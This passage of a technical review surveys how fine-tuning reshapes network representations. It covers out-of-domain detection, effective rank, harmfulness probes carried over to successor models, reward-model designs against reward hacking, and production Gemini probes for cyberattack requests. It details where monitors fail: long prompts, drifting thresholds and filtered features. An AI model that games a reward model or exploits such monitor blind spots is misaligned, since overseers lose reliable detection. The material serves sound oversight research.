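In the paper's own results, for example, the highest class probability scored 76.6 per cent (lower is better) on images from other domains for the network fine-tuned on kidney tissue, which is not far from guessing. Mahalanobis distance scored 3.8 per cent on the same network, so the network plainly still contained the domain information.

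Yang and colleagues argue that collapse affects related domains too, citing a score of 41.0 per cent for ReAct, a detector that cuts off unusually large activations, at telling chest X-rays from images of colon tissue. But the simplest detector they tried, which uses the highest class probability, scored 3.3 per cent on the same task with the same network.

Other cases are unresolved. When the network was fine-tuned on photographs of food, no detector that relied on that network alone scored below 52 per cent on other domains. However, none of these detectors learns its weights from labelled out-of-domain images, and a probe that did might succeed.

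### Checking the domain with a frozen copy

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is to check the domain and the class with different networks.

1. Run the training images through a frozen pretrained network and measure how far each one lies from its 50th-nearest neighbour.
2. Choose a threshold that 99 per cent of the training images fall within.
3. Reject any new image that lies beyond the threshold, because it probably comes from another domain.
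4. Pass the remaining images to an ordinary detector that reads the fine-tuned network.

Adding this filter before the nearest-neighbour detector on the fine-tuned ResNet improved the detector's result from 25.8 to 2.5 per cent on other domains but hardly changed it on unfamiliar classes (64.4 to 64.3 per cent). The frozen network also separated colon tissue from chest X-rays almost perfectly, although Yang and colleagues believe its pretraining data included neither.

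The filter works badly when the training set contains odd images. A dataset of rocks included what looks like a marble countertop, and outliers like this raised the threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. The combined detector then scored 52.5 per cent on other domains (lower is better). Lowering the threshold to cover 98 rather than 99 per cent of training images reduced the score to 27.9 per cent, but also led the filter to reject more genuine rocks.

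The filter's success shows that the frozen features carry domain information in a usable form. Yang and colleagues also treat it as strong evidence for their theorem, but the filter doesn't use the fine-tuned network, so it would work just as well if that network had lost no information. This hardly matters to an operator who only wants to catch misfiled images. Keeping a copy of the pretrained network takes few resources, and the operator then doesn't have to find out what fine-tuning did.

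### Label blindness

Conversely, training without labels can discard information about the labels. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, studied networks that learn from a task built from the images themselves, such as predicting how far a photograph has been rotated. If the features needed for that task are independent of the features that determine a label, a minimal representation carries no information about the label, which they call label blindness. Selecting the training images by label doesn't help, because selecting on one of two independent features gives no information about the other.

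To test this, they held out a quarter of the classes in three datasets and measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

| What the network learned from | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Matching altered copies of an image | 0.520 to 0.550 | 0.525 to 0.527 | 0.611 to 0.644 |
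| Predicting rotation | 0.461 to 0.466 | 0.507 to 0.511 | 0.497 to 0.507 |

(The ranges cover two ways of measuring distance.)

Detectors based on CLIP reached 0.811 on cars and 0.849 on food but only 0.587 on faces. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute this difference to CLIP's training captions. Captions often name the make and model of a car, but an image captioned "angry" may show a fist and no face.

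Scores near 0.5 fit the theorem, but they don't establish that the networks had erased information about facial expressions. Both detectors for the networks trained without labels measure distances between activations, so larger differences in identity, pose and lighting could swamp a faint signal for expression, as the easy feature did in Lampinen and colleagues' bit strings. A probe trained on labelled expressions could show whether the signal is faint or missing.

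### Neural collapse and distorted features

Earlier work had described two ways in which narrow training rearranges a network's activations. One is neural collapse, which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reported in image classifiers that were trained further after they had stopped making mistakes on the training images. As training continued, the last-layer activations for images of the same class moved closer to the class average. If they reached it exactly, every training X-ray of a given disease would produce the same last-layer activations, which would carry no information about those images other than the disease.

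The evidence doesn't show that neural collapse erases the differences within a class. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) describes the variance within classes as tending to zero relative to the distance between class averages. This ratio can shrink merely because the averages move apart. If two X-rays of the same disease stay 1 unit apart while the gap between diseases grows from 10 units to 1,000, a probe with the same precision can distinguish the two X-rays as well as before. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) adds that idealised mathematical models collapse exactly, whereas the deepest features of real networks usually become less variable without collapsing completely. Like the clusters that Goldfeld and colleagues found, this partial collapse makes facts outside the task harder to read but doesn't erase them.

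The other change is feature distortion, described by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A very small network is enough to show it. Let the input be two numbers, x₁ and x₂, from which the network computes one feature and then an output:

feature = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂,  output = v · feature

The right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so fine-tuning only has to set v to 2. Now suppose x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example.

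If training changes only v, v ends at 2 and the network is right on every input. If training changes all three weights in tiny steps, starting from v = 0, v ends at about 1.25 and b₁ at about 1.60. Their product is 2, so the network is still right on every fine-tuning example. But x₂ is zero in all of those examples, so the gradient for b₂ is zero and b₂ stays at 1. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network therefore outputs about 1.25 instead of 2.

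Fine-tuning has not erased x₂, because the feature still responds to it exactly as before. The error comes from the head, which now fits the part of the feature that changed but not the part that stayed the same. A monitor trained only on familiar examples could fail on unfamiliar ones for the same reason.

Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only the last layer across ten shifts in the kind of image. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like the training ones (85.1 against 82.9 per cent on average) but less accurate on the shifted ones (59.3 against 66.2). The best method was to train the last layer first and then the whole network, which gave 85.7 and 68.9 per cent. The last layer already fits when the other layers start training, so they need to change less. In a test on pictures of animals, this method changed the activations about a twentieth as much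 as full fine-tuning did.

That test also shows that real networks only partly fit the theory. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the activations by an average of 0.0188 for images of animals like those in the training set and 0.0167 for shifted images. The first change was larger, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. The results also depended on the quality of pretraining, since full fine-tuning was better on both kinds of image when Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pretrained network.

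### Effective rank in language models

A language model has no obvious equivalent of a foreign X-ray, and researchers have often compared its activations before and after further training with summary statistics. A popular one is effective rank, which estimates how many directions the activations use. Record the activations for many inputs, find the perpendicular directions along which they vary, and let pᵢ be the share of the total variance that lies along direction i. Then

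effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

When the variance is split between two directions, the effective rank is 2 if the split is equal and 1.38 if 90 per cent lies along one of them.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) follows this quantity through the training of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Its developers trained the pretrained model in three further stages.

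- **Supervised fine-tuning** teaches the model to reproduce example answers to instructions. Effective rank rose steadily.
- **Direct preference optimisation** raises the probability of answers that people preferred relative to answers that they rejected. Effective rank rose again.
- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** lets the model try problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and rewards correct answers. Effective rank fell steadily.

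Li and colleagues link the fall to a loss of variety in the model's answers. They measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning improved pass@16. But the model's pass@256 was lower than before reinforcement learning, and lower than that of a copy saved partway through.

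The two results are compatible because pass@k depends mostly on how reliably a model solves problems when k is small, and on how many it can solve at all when k is large. A model that always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60 per cent at every k. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem on each try scores 15 per cent at k = 16 but 92 per cent at k = 256. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more reliable on some problems, but almost eliminated the rare correct answers it would have given on others.

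This evidence covers only what the model writes, so it doesn't show whether an overseer could read fewer facts from the activations. Li and colleagues also describe their findings as mainly correlational, so the change in rank may not have caused the change in variety. A higher rank also doesn't make a model better on all data. When they fine-tuned copies of a smaller model from successive stages of pretraining on one set of conversations, the copies with more pretraining had a higher effective rank and fitted those conversations better, but did no better on a different set.

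In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) report a much larger fall after training a language model to forecast numerical series. They sorted the numbers in each series into 1,024 bins and trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers, to predict the next values. When they then gave the model ordinary text again, the effective rank of its activations, averaged over the layers, had dropped from about 165 to about 25, and the model had become worse at predicting text.

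Roger and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting. Part of the damage may have occurred because the bins took over the first 1,024 entries in the model's vocabulary, which had previously stood for pieces of text. On numerical series, the average effective rank fell only from about 50 to about 27, rising in the middle layers and falling in the early and late ones. The experiment covers one small model and a drastic change of task, so it provides little evidence of how much damage ordinary fine-tuning would do.

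### Why rank is not information

Effective rank measures how evenly the variance is spread across directions, which can change without any loss of information. The fall from 165 to 25 therefore does not show that the activations lost most of what they contained. For example, two independent numbers of equal variance have an effective rank of 2. Dividing one of them by 10 lowers the effective rank to 1.06, but a linear probe can still read both numbers.

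Rank can also be high when a network has learned nothing. Roger and colleagues trained a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3 for comparison. Its effective rank on numerical series started at about 440, far above the pretrained model's, and fell to about 10 within 500 steps while its forecasts improved.

Li and colleagues provide direct evidence that variance is a poor guide to what a model uses. In six language models, the information needed to answer multiple-choice science questions lay almost entirely outside the ten directions of greatest variance in the activations. Removing those ten directions changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. Keeping only those ten reduced it from 84–97 per cent to 16–23 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

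Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the forecasting model's activations almost surely still identify the text it reads. But the fall in rank is a warning to an overseer who relies on distances or on the directions of greatest variance. The overseer has to fit a probe for a particular fact before and after training to find out whether that fact has become harder to read from the activations.

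### Reusing a probe on a later model

That comparison has been made for one property of obvious interest, whether a request is harmful. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes on four pretrained models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that learned to reason from 800,000 examples selected with the help of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

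The training prompts came from XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. For example, a safe request about how to kill a Python process is paired with an unsafe one about how to kill a person. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of request that weren't in its training data. A model's safety direction runs from its average activations for safe requests to its average for unsafe ones, and the table also gives the angle between the old and new directions.

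| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: change in AUC | Chat: rotation | Chat: change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The probes worked about as well on the successors as on the original models, and the size of the rotation didn't predict how much their performance changed. Distillation rotated most unrelated directions by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness. By a simple calculation, a rotation of 30 to 35 degrees should leave a probe with 82 to 86 per cent of the separation between safe and unsafe requests, but the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent on the distilled models. This is probably because a linear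 probe's score depends only on movement along its own weights, and part of the rotation was in other directions.

Tsatsos also trained new probes on the successors. In all eight cases, the new probe scored higher on its model than the original probe had on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052. Further training had, if anything, made the property slightly easier to read. This is less surprising for the chat models, since developers usually train them to refuse harmful requests, which directly rewards the distinction.

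A monitor may need adjustment even if its AUC is stable. On a second collection, OR-Bench, the original probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent of them. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if all the scores rise together, it stays the same while more harmless requests cross the threshold. Thresholds also carried over badly between collections. One that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

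The probes' advantage over a classifier that saw only the text of the request also shrank on OR-Bench. The classifier scored 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes, and 0.640 on OR-Bench, where the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. So part of what carried over from model to model was probably sensitivity to alarming language, which most language models would benefit from keeping.

Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model have a mixed record on its chat version. In an earlier comparison that Tsatsos cites, one trained on base Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model itself, but one trained on a small base Gemma model reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

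Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone, because the ones available for these base models had hardly changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. A probe would almost certainly still work after such a small change, but that wouldn't show whether it would work after longer reinforcement learning that changed the model more.

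## Reward models: whether to keep more information or less

Developers train many chat models to give answers people like by using a second network, called a reward model, to score their responses. A reward model is usually a copy of a language model that has been trained further on an especially narrow task, which is to output one number per response. Researchers have tried to improve reward models both by keeping more of what the language model represented and by filtering more of it out.

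In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their picks from the text. The developer then trains the chat model, known here as the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. To make a reward model, developers usually replace a language model's token-predicting head with a small reward head, which turns the activations at the last token into a score.

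### One number per response

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer either one is 50 per cent. A lead of 2 points raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 88 per cent. Training minimises the log loss of these predictions on the raters' actual choices.

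The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves it unchanged. This does no harm when the scores are used to train a policy, because every response to that prompt gains equally. But an overseer can't assume that a response scoring 3 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 1 on another, or reliably flag bad responses across prompts with a single cutoff score.

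This loss has its own version of the Bayes quotient. If raters' choices follow the formula, a representation is sufficient as long as a head can recover each response's score from it, up to a constant for each prompt. One number per response is enough, and the network can give two responses to the same prompt identical activations if their scores are equal.

A network that needs only one number may still keep much more information. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) similarly argues that, in ordinary language models, one number can hold everything the activations reveal about whether the model will answer correctly. In a 14-billion-weight model, a probe predicted correctness about as well from less than 1 per cent of a layer's units as from all of them. The rest of the layer still held other information, since the model had to write the answer.

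### When priorities change

Suppose raters value a response at its helpfulness minus twice its harm. Answer A is very useful but includes a slightly risky tip, while answer B is dull and safe.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Score now | Score if harm counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A minimal representation keeps only the current score, which is the same for both answers. Suppose the developer adapts the model for schoolchildren and decides that harm should count four times. B should then score 2 points more than A, but no new head can rank it higher, because the head receives the same number for both. Even with unlimited new comparisons, its best forecast is 50 per cent, which gives an average log loss of 1 bit per comparison of A with B. A head that received helpfulness and harm separately could reduce that loss to 0.53 bits.

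A network that represents helpfulness and harm separately has the same loss today as one that keeps only the score. To update the first network, the developer only has to fit a new linear head with weights of 1 for helpfulness and −4 for harm.

Real reward models probably lie between these extremes. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof suggests that the activations of a reward model built on a transformer still identify the response, so the difference between A and B is unlikely to vanish completely, though training may make it faint. But the score is a single number. Training a policy on it doesn't favour either answer, and someone who watches only the score can't tell which kind of answer the policy has learned to write.

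### What comparisons leave undetermined

The arbitrary constant for each prompt is a case of partial identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. They classify these ambiguities for several kinds of data, including comparisons, and work out which ones matter for a given use.

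Gaps in the data create more ambiguity. If the better response was also the longer one in every comparison, a model that rewards quality and a model that rewards length would fit the data equally well. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

Raters may also base their choices on information that the reward model never receives, such as their own priorities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls this hidden context. Suppose 60 per cent of raters value response A at 2 and the other 40 per cent value it at −4, while all of them value response B at 0. A's average value is −0.4, so B is better on average. But if each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins 54 per cent of the comparisons and gets a score 0.14 higher than B's. The minority's strong objection has little effect on the score because each comparison records which response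 a rater chose, but not how strongly they preferred it.

The same 54 per cent could come from raters who all slightly prefer A. From this pair alone, the reward model can't distinguish a mild consensus from a serious conflict, because its input doesn't identify who made each choice. That information was missing from the start, so the network didn't discard it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes that the reward model output a distribution of possible values for each response instead of a single score. This can help detect hidden context, and it lets a developer favour responses that even the less satisfied raters would accept. The paper leaves open when the estimated distributions are accurate.

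### Keeping the language model's features

Most work on improving reward models aims to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score highly but that people would not prefer. These responses usually score highly because of superficial features, such as length, that were correlated with good responses in the training data. Researchers therefore judge their methods mainly by how well the scores generalise to new data, and seldom by what an overseer could learn from the activations.

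Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, suspected that feature distortion was part of the problem, because the reward head starts with random weights. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the original token-predicting head next to the reward head. Both heads read the same activations, and training minimises

(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss

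where α sets the balance. In the most reliable version, the text loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the response that the rater chose. To predict that text well, the activations have to keep many distinctions that the score doesn't need.

The idea came from a game in which the reward model trains against a policy that searches for responses the reward model scores too highly. The optimal policy has an exact formula, so the game reduces to the reward loss plus two text losses. GRM relaxes this result by giving the text loss its own output head.

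The table shows how often reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small language model, matched the recorded preference. The familiar comparisons come from the same collection as the training data. HHH-Alignment tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and MT-Bench contains people's choices between chatbot answers.

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Familiar comparisons | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
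|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model, new head | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Standard | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Three standard models combined | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| GRM | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Standard | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| GRM | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

GRM gained most on unfamiliar comparisons. The frozen model did worst, although it kept all of its pretrained features. Its activations presumably still identified every response, but the small nonlinear head couldn't predict raters' preferences from them. So preserving the old features isn't enough, and training also has to put the relevant information into a format the head can use.

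GRM also resisted reward hacking better than the standard reward model. Yang, Ding and colleagues had a policy write up to 405 responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. They scored the picks with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for people. With reward models of 7 billion weights, GRM's picks reached an average gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the standard model's.

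It is less clear that GRM worked by preserving information. On HHH-Alignment, its advantage grew from 6.4 points with 400,000 training comparisons to 8.4 with 40,000. A method that mainly prevents overfitting would show the same pattern, and Yang, Ding and colleagues list preventing overfitting as one of GRM's benefits. The text loss also trains the model on the preferred responses, which may teach it more about what people prefer. Testing whether GRM keeps more facts would require fitting the same probes to its activations and to the standard model's.

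### Filtering out what raters don't reward

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take the opposite approach. Their reward model, InfoRM, places an information bottleneck between the language model and the reward head. If X is the pair of responses, Y is the rater's choice and S is what passes through the bottleneck, they maximise

I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y)

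The trade-off is the usual one, except that the penalty covers only information about the responses that goes beyond the rater's choice.

Neither quantity is easy to calculate, so the model uses a substitute.

1. For each response, the language model outputs a mean μ and a spread s for every number in the bottleneck.
2. The model draws each number at random from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the reward head turns the drawn numbers into a score.
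3. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus β times a penalty. For each number, the penalty is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

The penalty is zero when the mean is 0 and the spread is 1. If that holds for every response, the number is pure noise and gives the head no information. To send information, the model has to move the mean or narrow the spread, which raises the penalty.

Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with standard reward models built on four language models. On four unfamiliar benchmarks, InfoRM was more accurate in every case, by 0.4 to 6.2 points. On familiar data, the two were mostly within half a point of each other. Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote much shorter responses, which suggests that the bottleneck filtered out some of the reward for length.

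GPT-4, acting as judge, usually rated the policies trained with InfoRM higher. A common safeguard penalises the policy for moving its token probabilities too far from where they started. When the standard reward model was used with this safeguard and InfoRM without it, InfoRM's Qwen2.5-7B policy won 29.7 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and lost 37.8 per cent. This result qualifies the paper's statement that InfoRM consistently beats other reward models.

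### Finding reward hacking by its outliers

Filtering also made it easier to monitor training for reward hacking. Miao and colleagues recorded the bottleneck's numbers for responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. They then measured how far each later response lay from these using Mahalanobis distance, which Yang, Kar and colleagues also used to detect unfamiliar images. Miao and colleagues counted a response as an outlier if a distance that large would occur less than 1 per cent of the time among the earlier responses. They treated a rising share of outliers during training as a warning sign of reward hacking.

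As a check, GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off target, or wordy and repetitive. In all four language models and on 15 datasets, the hacked responses lay much further out than the normal ones. In a standard reward model, outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably correspond to hacking.

A rough calculation shows why a filter could help. If activations are normally distributed in d dimensions, the squared distance averages d and typically varies by about √(2d). Suppose hacking moves a response by 5 standard deviations in a single direction, which adds about 25 to its squared distance. That increase stands out in 10 dimensions, where the normal variation is about 4.5, but not in 4,000, where it is about 89.

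A probe trained on labelled examples of hacking wouldn't have this problem, because it could read the one direction that matters. The filter therefore helps most when an overseer has no examples of the hack, but it only helps if the hack affects something the filter keeps. Miao and colleagues based their comparison with the standard model on a two-dimensional plot, so a detector designed for the standard model might still work. The labels also came from GPT-4, which checked for known kinds of hacking and would have labelled a hack it didn't recognise as normal.

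The distance can also serve as a safeguard during training. When Miao and colleagues penalised the policy for producing outlier responses, the Qwen2.5-7B policy that had lost on harmlessness won 33.9 per cent of comparisons and lost 27.1 per cent.

### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend InfoRM in a way that keeps more information. Their model, CausalRM, splits the language model's final activations into two noisy parts. The main part has 128 numbers and is all that the reward head can read. The side part has 512 numbers and is meant to hold features such as length and flattery. The loss adds four terms to the usual one:

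- a penalty on information in the main part, as in InfoRM
- a similar penalty on the side part
- a reconstruction error, which rewards the two parts for jointly preserving the original activations
- an adversarial term, in which a second head learns to predict the rater's choice from the side part while the rest of the network learns to make it fail

The adversarial term works like the one in Jacobsen and colleagues' image classifier. It pushes evidence about preferences into the part of the representation that the reward head uses.

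Yang, Yang and colleagues tested the models on mathematics and dialogue. For one dialogue test, they planted a misleading cue in the training data by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred responses and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it equally often to both.

| Test | Standard | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better solution, familiar mathematics | 67.9% | 66.1% | 70.1% |
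| Picks the better solution, unfamiliar mathematics | 83.0% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Picks the better response, unfamiliar dialogue | 59.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Accuracy lost to the planted cue, familiar dialogue | 11.4 points | 4.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Policy's final answers correct, familiar mathematics | 67.8% | 48.0% | 74.0% |
| Score falls when a correct answer becomes wrong | 65.0% | 29.1% | 86.1% |

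Both filtering methods made the score less sensitive to the planted cue. CausalRM's scores also hardly changed with the length of a solution. Splitting the representation seems to have helped CausalRM ignore superficial features without ignoring the answer.

### When the filter removes something important

InfoRM's results in mathematics show how filtering can go wrong. The policy got 66.9 per cent of the familiar problems right before reinforcement learning, but only 48.0 per cent after training with InfoRM. Yang, Yang and colleagues found that the trained policy often stopped early or left out the required box for its final answer, so the marking program couldn't find an answer to check.

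The last row of the table suggests a reason. The researchers took correct solutions and changed only the final answer to a wrong one. InfoRM's score fell in just 29.1 per cent of cases, so the reward model was largely insensitive to whether the answer was correct, the most important fact about a solution. In its training data, correct answers presumably went together with other signs of a good solution. A model trained to keep little information can rely on those signs and discard the answer, which does little harm until the policy learns to produce the signs without a correct answer.

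The problem may be the strength of the bottleneck rather than the idea of using one. Yang, Yang and colleagues followed InfoRM's recommended settings, including a weight of 0.1 on the information penalty. They used 0.001 for CausalRM and report that raising the weight on the main part to 0.01 reduced its accuracy, because the penalty began to suppress information about preferences. InfoRM's developers might have chosen a weaker penalty for mathematics. Still, an engineer has to choose the strength before knowing which details the policy will exploit.

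Dropping the penalties altogether didn't work either. CausalRM's accuracy on familiar mathematics fell from 70.1 to 60.4 per cent, below the standard model's 67.9. The standard model has no such penalties, so the drop may reflect instability in CausalRM's design more than the value of discarding information.

### Which concerns count as bias

Any filter needs a way to separate biases from values. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) analyse two ways in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. In one, the developer names the bias, such as length, and the method keeps only the underlying factors that are statistically independent of it. They prove that this part of the representation can be recovered under certain assumptions, up to a reversible change of format. But the method also removes factors that are merely correlated with the bias, so if detailed answers tend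 to be long, filtering by length may remove some information about detail.

The researchers specified the bias in their experiments. In one test, "Yes, you are right." appeared mostly with correct answers in training but less reliably afterwards. The new method's worst-case accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for a standard reward model. In another test, positive product reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the figures were 60 and 31 per cent. These are large improvements, though 60 per cent isn't far above guessing.

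A developer who can't name the bias can compare raters instead. Ng and colleagues prove that, given enough variety among raters, the factors they all use can be recovered. This works as a filter for bias only if every rater uses every legitimate factor and no bias is common to all of them. Suppose one rater cares about accuracy, clarity and length, while another cares about accuracy, clarity and privacy. The method keeps accuracy and clarity, but it discards privacy, a legitimate factor, along with the bias toward length. If every rater is swayed by confident wording, the method keeps that bias.

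This conflicts with *Distributional Preference Learning*, which treats disagreement between raters as something to detect and report. Filtering for shared factors removes the concerns that raters don't share, and those may be the ones an overseer most wants to know about.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, neither name a bias nor compare raters. Their model computes each score as a sum of factors,

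r(x, y) = Σₖ θₖ Φₖ

where θₖ is how strongly factor k is present in the response and Φₖ is how much it counts. Neither can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. The hope is that superficial features drop out because a few meaningful factors are enough to explain the raters' choices. Duan and colleagues report less reward hacking and scores that are easier to interpret.

This kind of breakdown could show whether answers A and B reach the same total through different factors. A developer could then change the factors' weights without retraining the whole model. But this works only for factors that the raters' original choices made worth keeping.

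### Do the two approaches conflict?

GRM and InfoRM seem to take opposite approaches to how much information a reward model should keep, yet both improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, GRM raised the score of a Mistral 7B reward model from 76.3 to 79.5 per cent, and InfoRM raised that of another from 70.0 to 72.1 per cent. The models used different versions of Mistral and different training data, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. Both methods limit how closely a model can fit the quirks of its training comparisons, which may explain why both help.

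GRM's text loss preserves information in the language model's activations, while InfoRM's bottleneck restricts what reaches the reward head, so a developer could use both. This would suit an overseer monitoring the policy who wants to detect a feature such as flattery from the activations without letting it affect the score. In Conklin and colleagues' study of 47 language models, some models gained information about preferences with little change in how much they kept about their input, which suggests that there need not be much of a trade-off between the two.

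Neither Miao and colleagues nor Yang, Yang and colleagues included GRM in their comparisons. In the closest recent test of preserving information, Yang, Yang and colleagues removed CausalRM's reconstruction term, so the two parts no longer had to preserve the original activations.

| Accuracy of CausalRM | With reconstruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar mathematics | 70.1% | 68.5% |
| Unfamiliar mathematics | 85.6% | 83.1% |
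| Familiar dialogue, planted cue | 70.6% | 70.2% |
| Unfamiliar dialogue, planted cue | 61.2% | 58.6% |

Preserving the activations helped more on unfamiliar data in both tasks, as it did for GRM. The gain is smaller than GRM's on HHH-Alignment, but the comparison is cleaner because the reconstruction term doesn't train the model to write the preferred responses.

A side part could also solve the problem of answers A and B. Raters' choices depend on helpfulness minus twice the harm, so the main part has to carry that number, which is 2 for both. If helpfulness and harm vary independently and by similar amounts, twice the helpfulness plus the harm is uncorrelated with the score. The adversarial term therefore has little reason to remove it from the side part, and the reconstruction term gives the model a reason to keep it. This second number is 9 for A and 4 for B. A new head that reads both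 parts can calculate the revised score, in which harm counts four times, as

(9 × main − 2 × side) / 5

which gives 0 for A and 2 for B, as it should.

In practice the side part may be less dependable. The side and main parts together have 640 numbers, while the language model's activations have over 3,000. The reconstruction term also has the same weakness as Spiridonov and colleagues' score for rebuilt image patches, so information about a rare or subtle kind of harm could be lost almost unnoticed. Yang, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the score responds to length and to the planted phrase, but this doesn't show whether a probe could still read those features from either part.

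An overseer can also probe the language model's activations instead of relying on the side part, since the filter comes after the language model in both InfoRM and CausalRM. But those activations may have changed too, because training the whole network uses errors at the reward head to adjust every layer. To guard against this, a developer who expects priorities to change can store the original comparisons and a copy of the language model from before reward training, then train a new reward model when needed.

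## Monitors and interpretability tools in use

Google DeepMind uses probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind these probes. They are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run. Gemini already computes its activations when it reads a request, so a probe adds very little computation, whereas having a second language model check every request could double the cost of serving requests.

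### A short request in a very long prompt

Kramár and colleagues recorded the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at one middle layer and trained probes to separate attack requests from harmless ones. Security experts labelled the short attack requests and similar harmless questions, such as how a well-known data breach worked. The team set each probe's threshold on separate data, counting a false alarm on ordinary requests as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

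The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations. For testing, it also built prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. These were mostly code, and some included an attack request before, after or within the code.

| Monitor | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, conversations |
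|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
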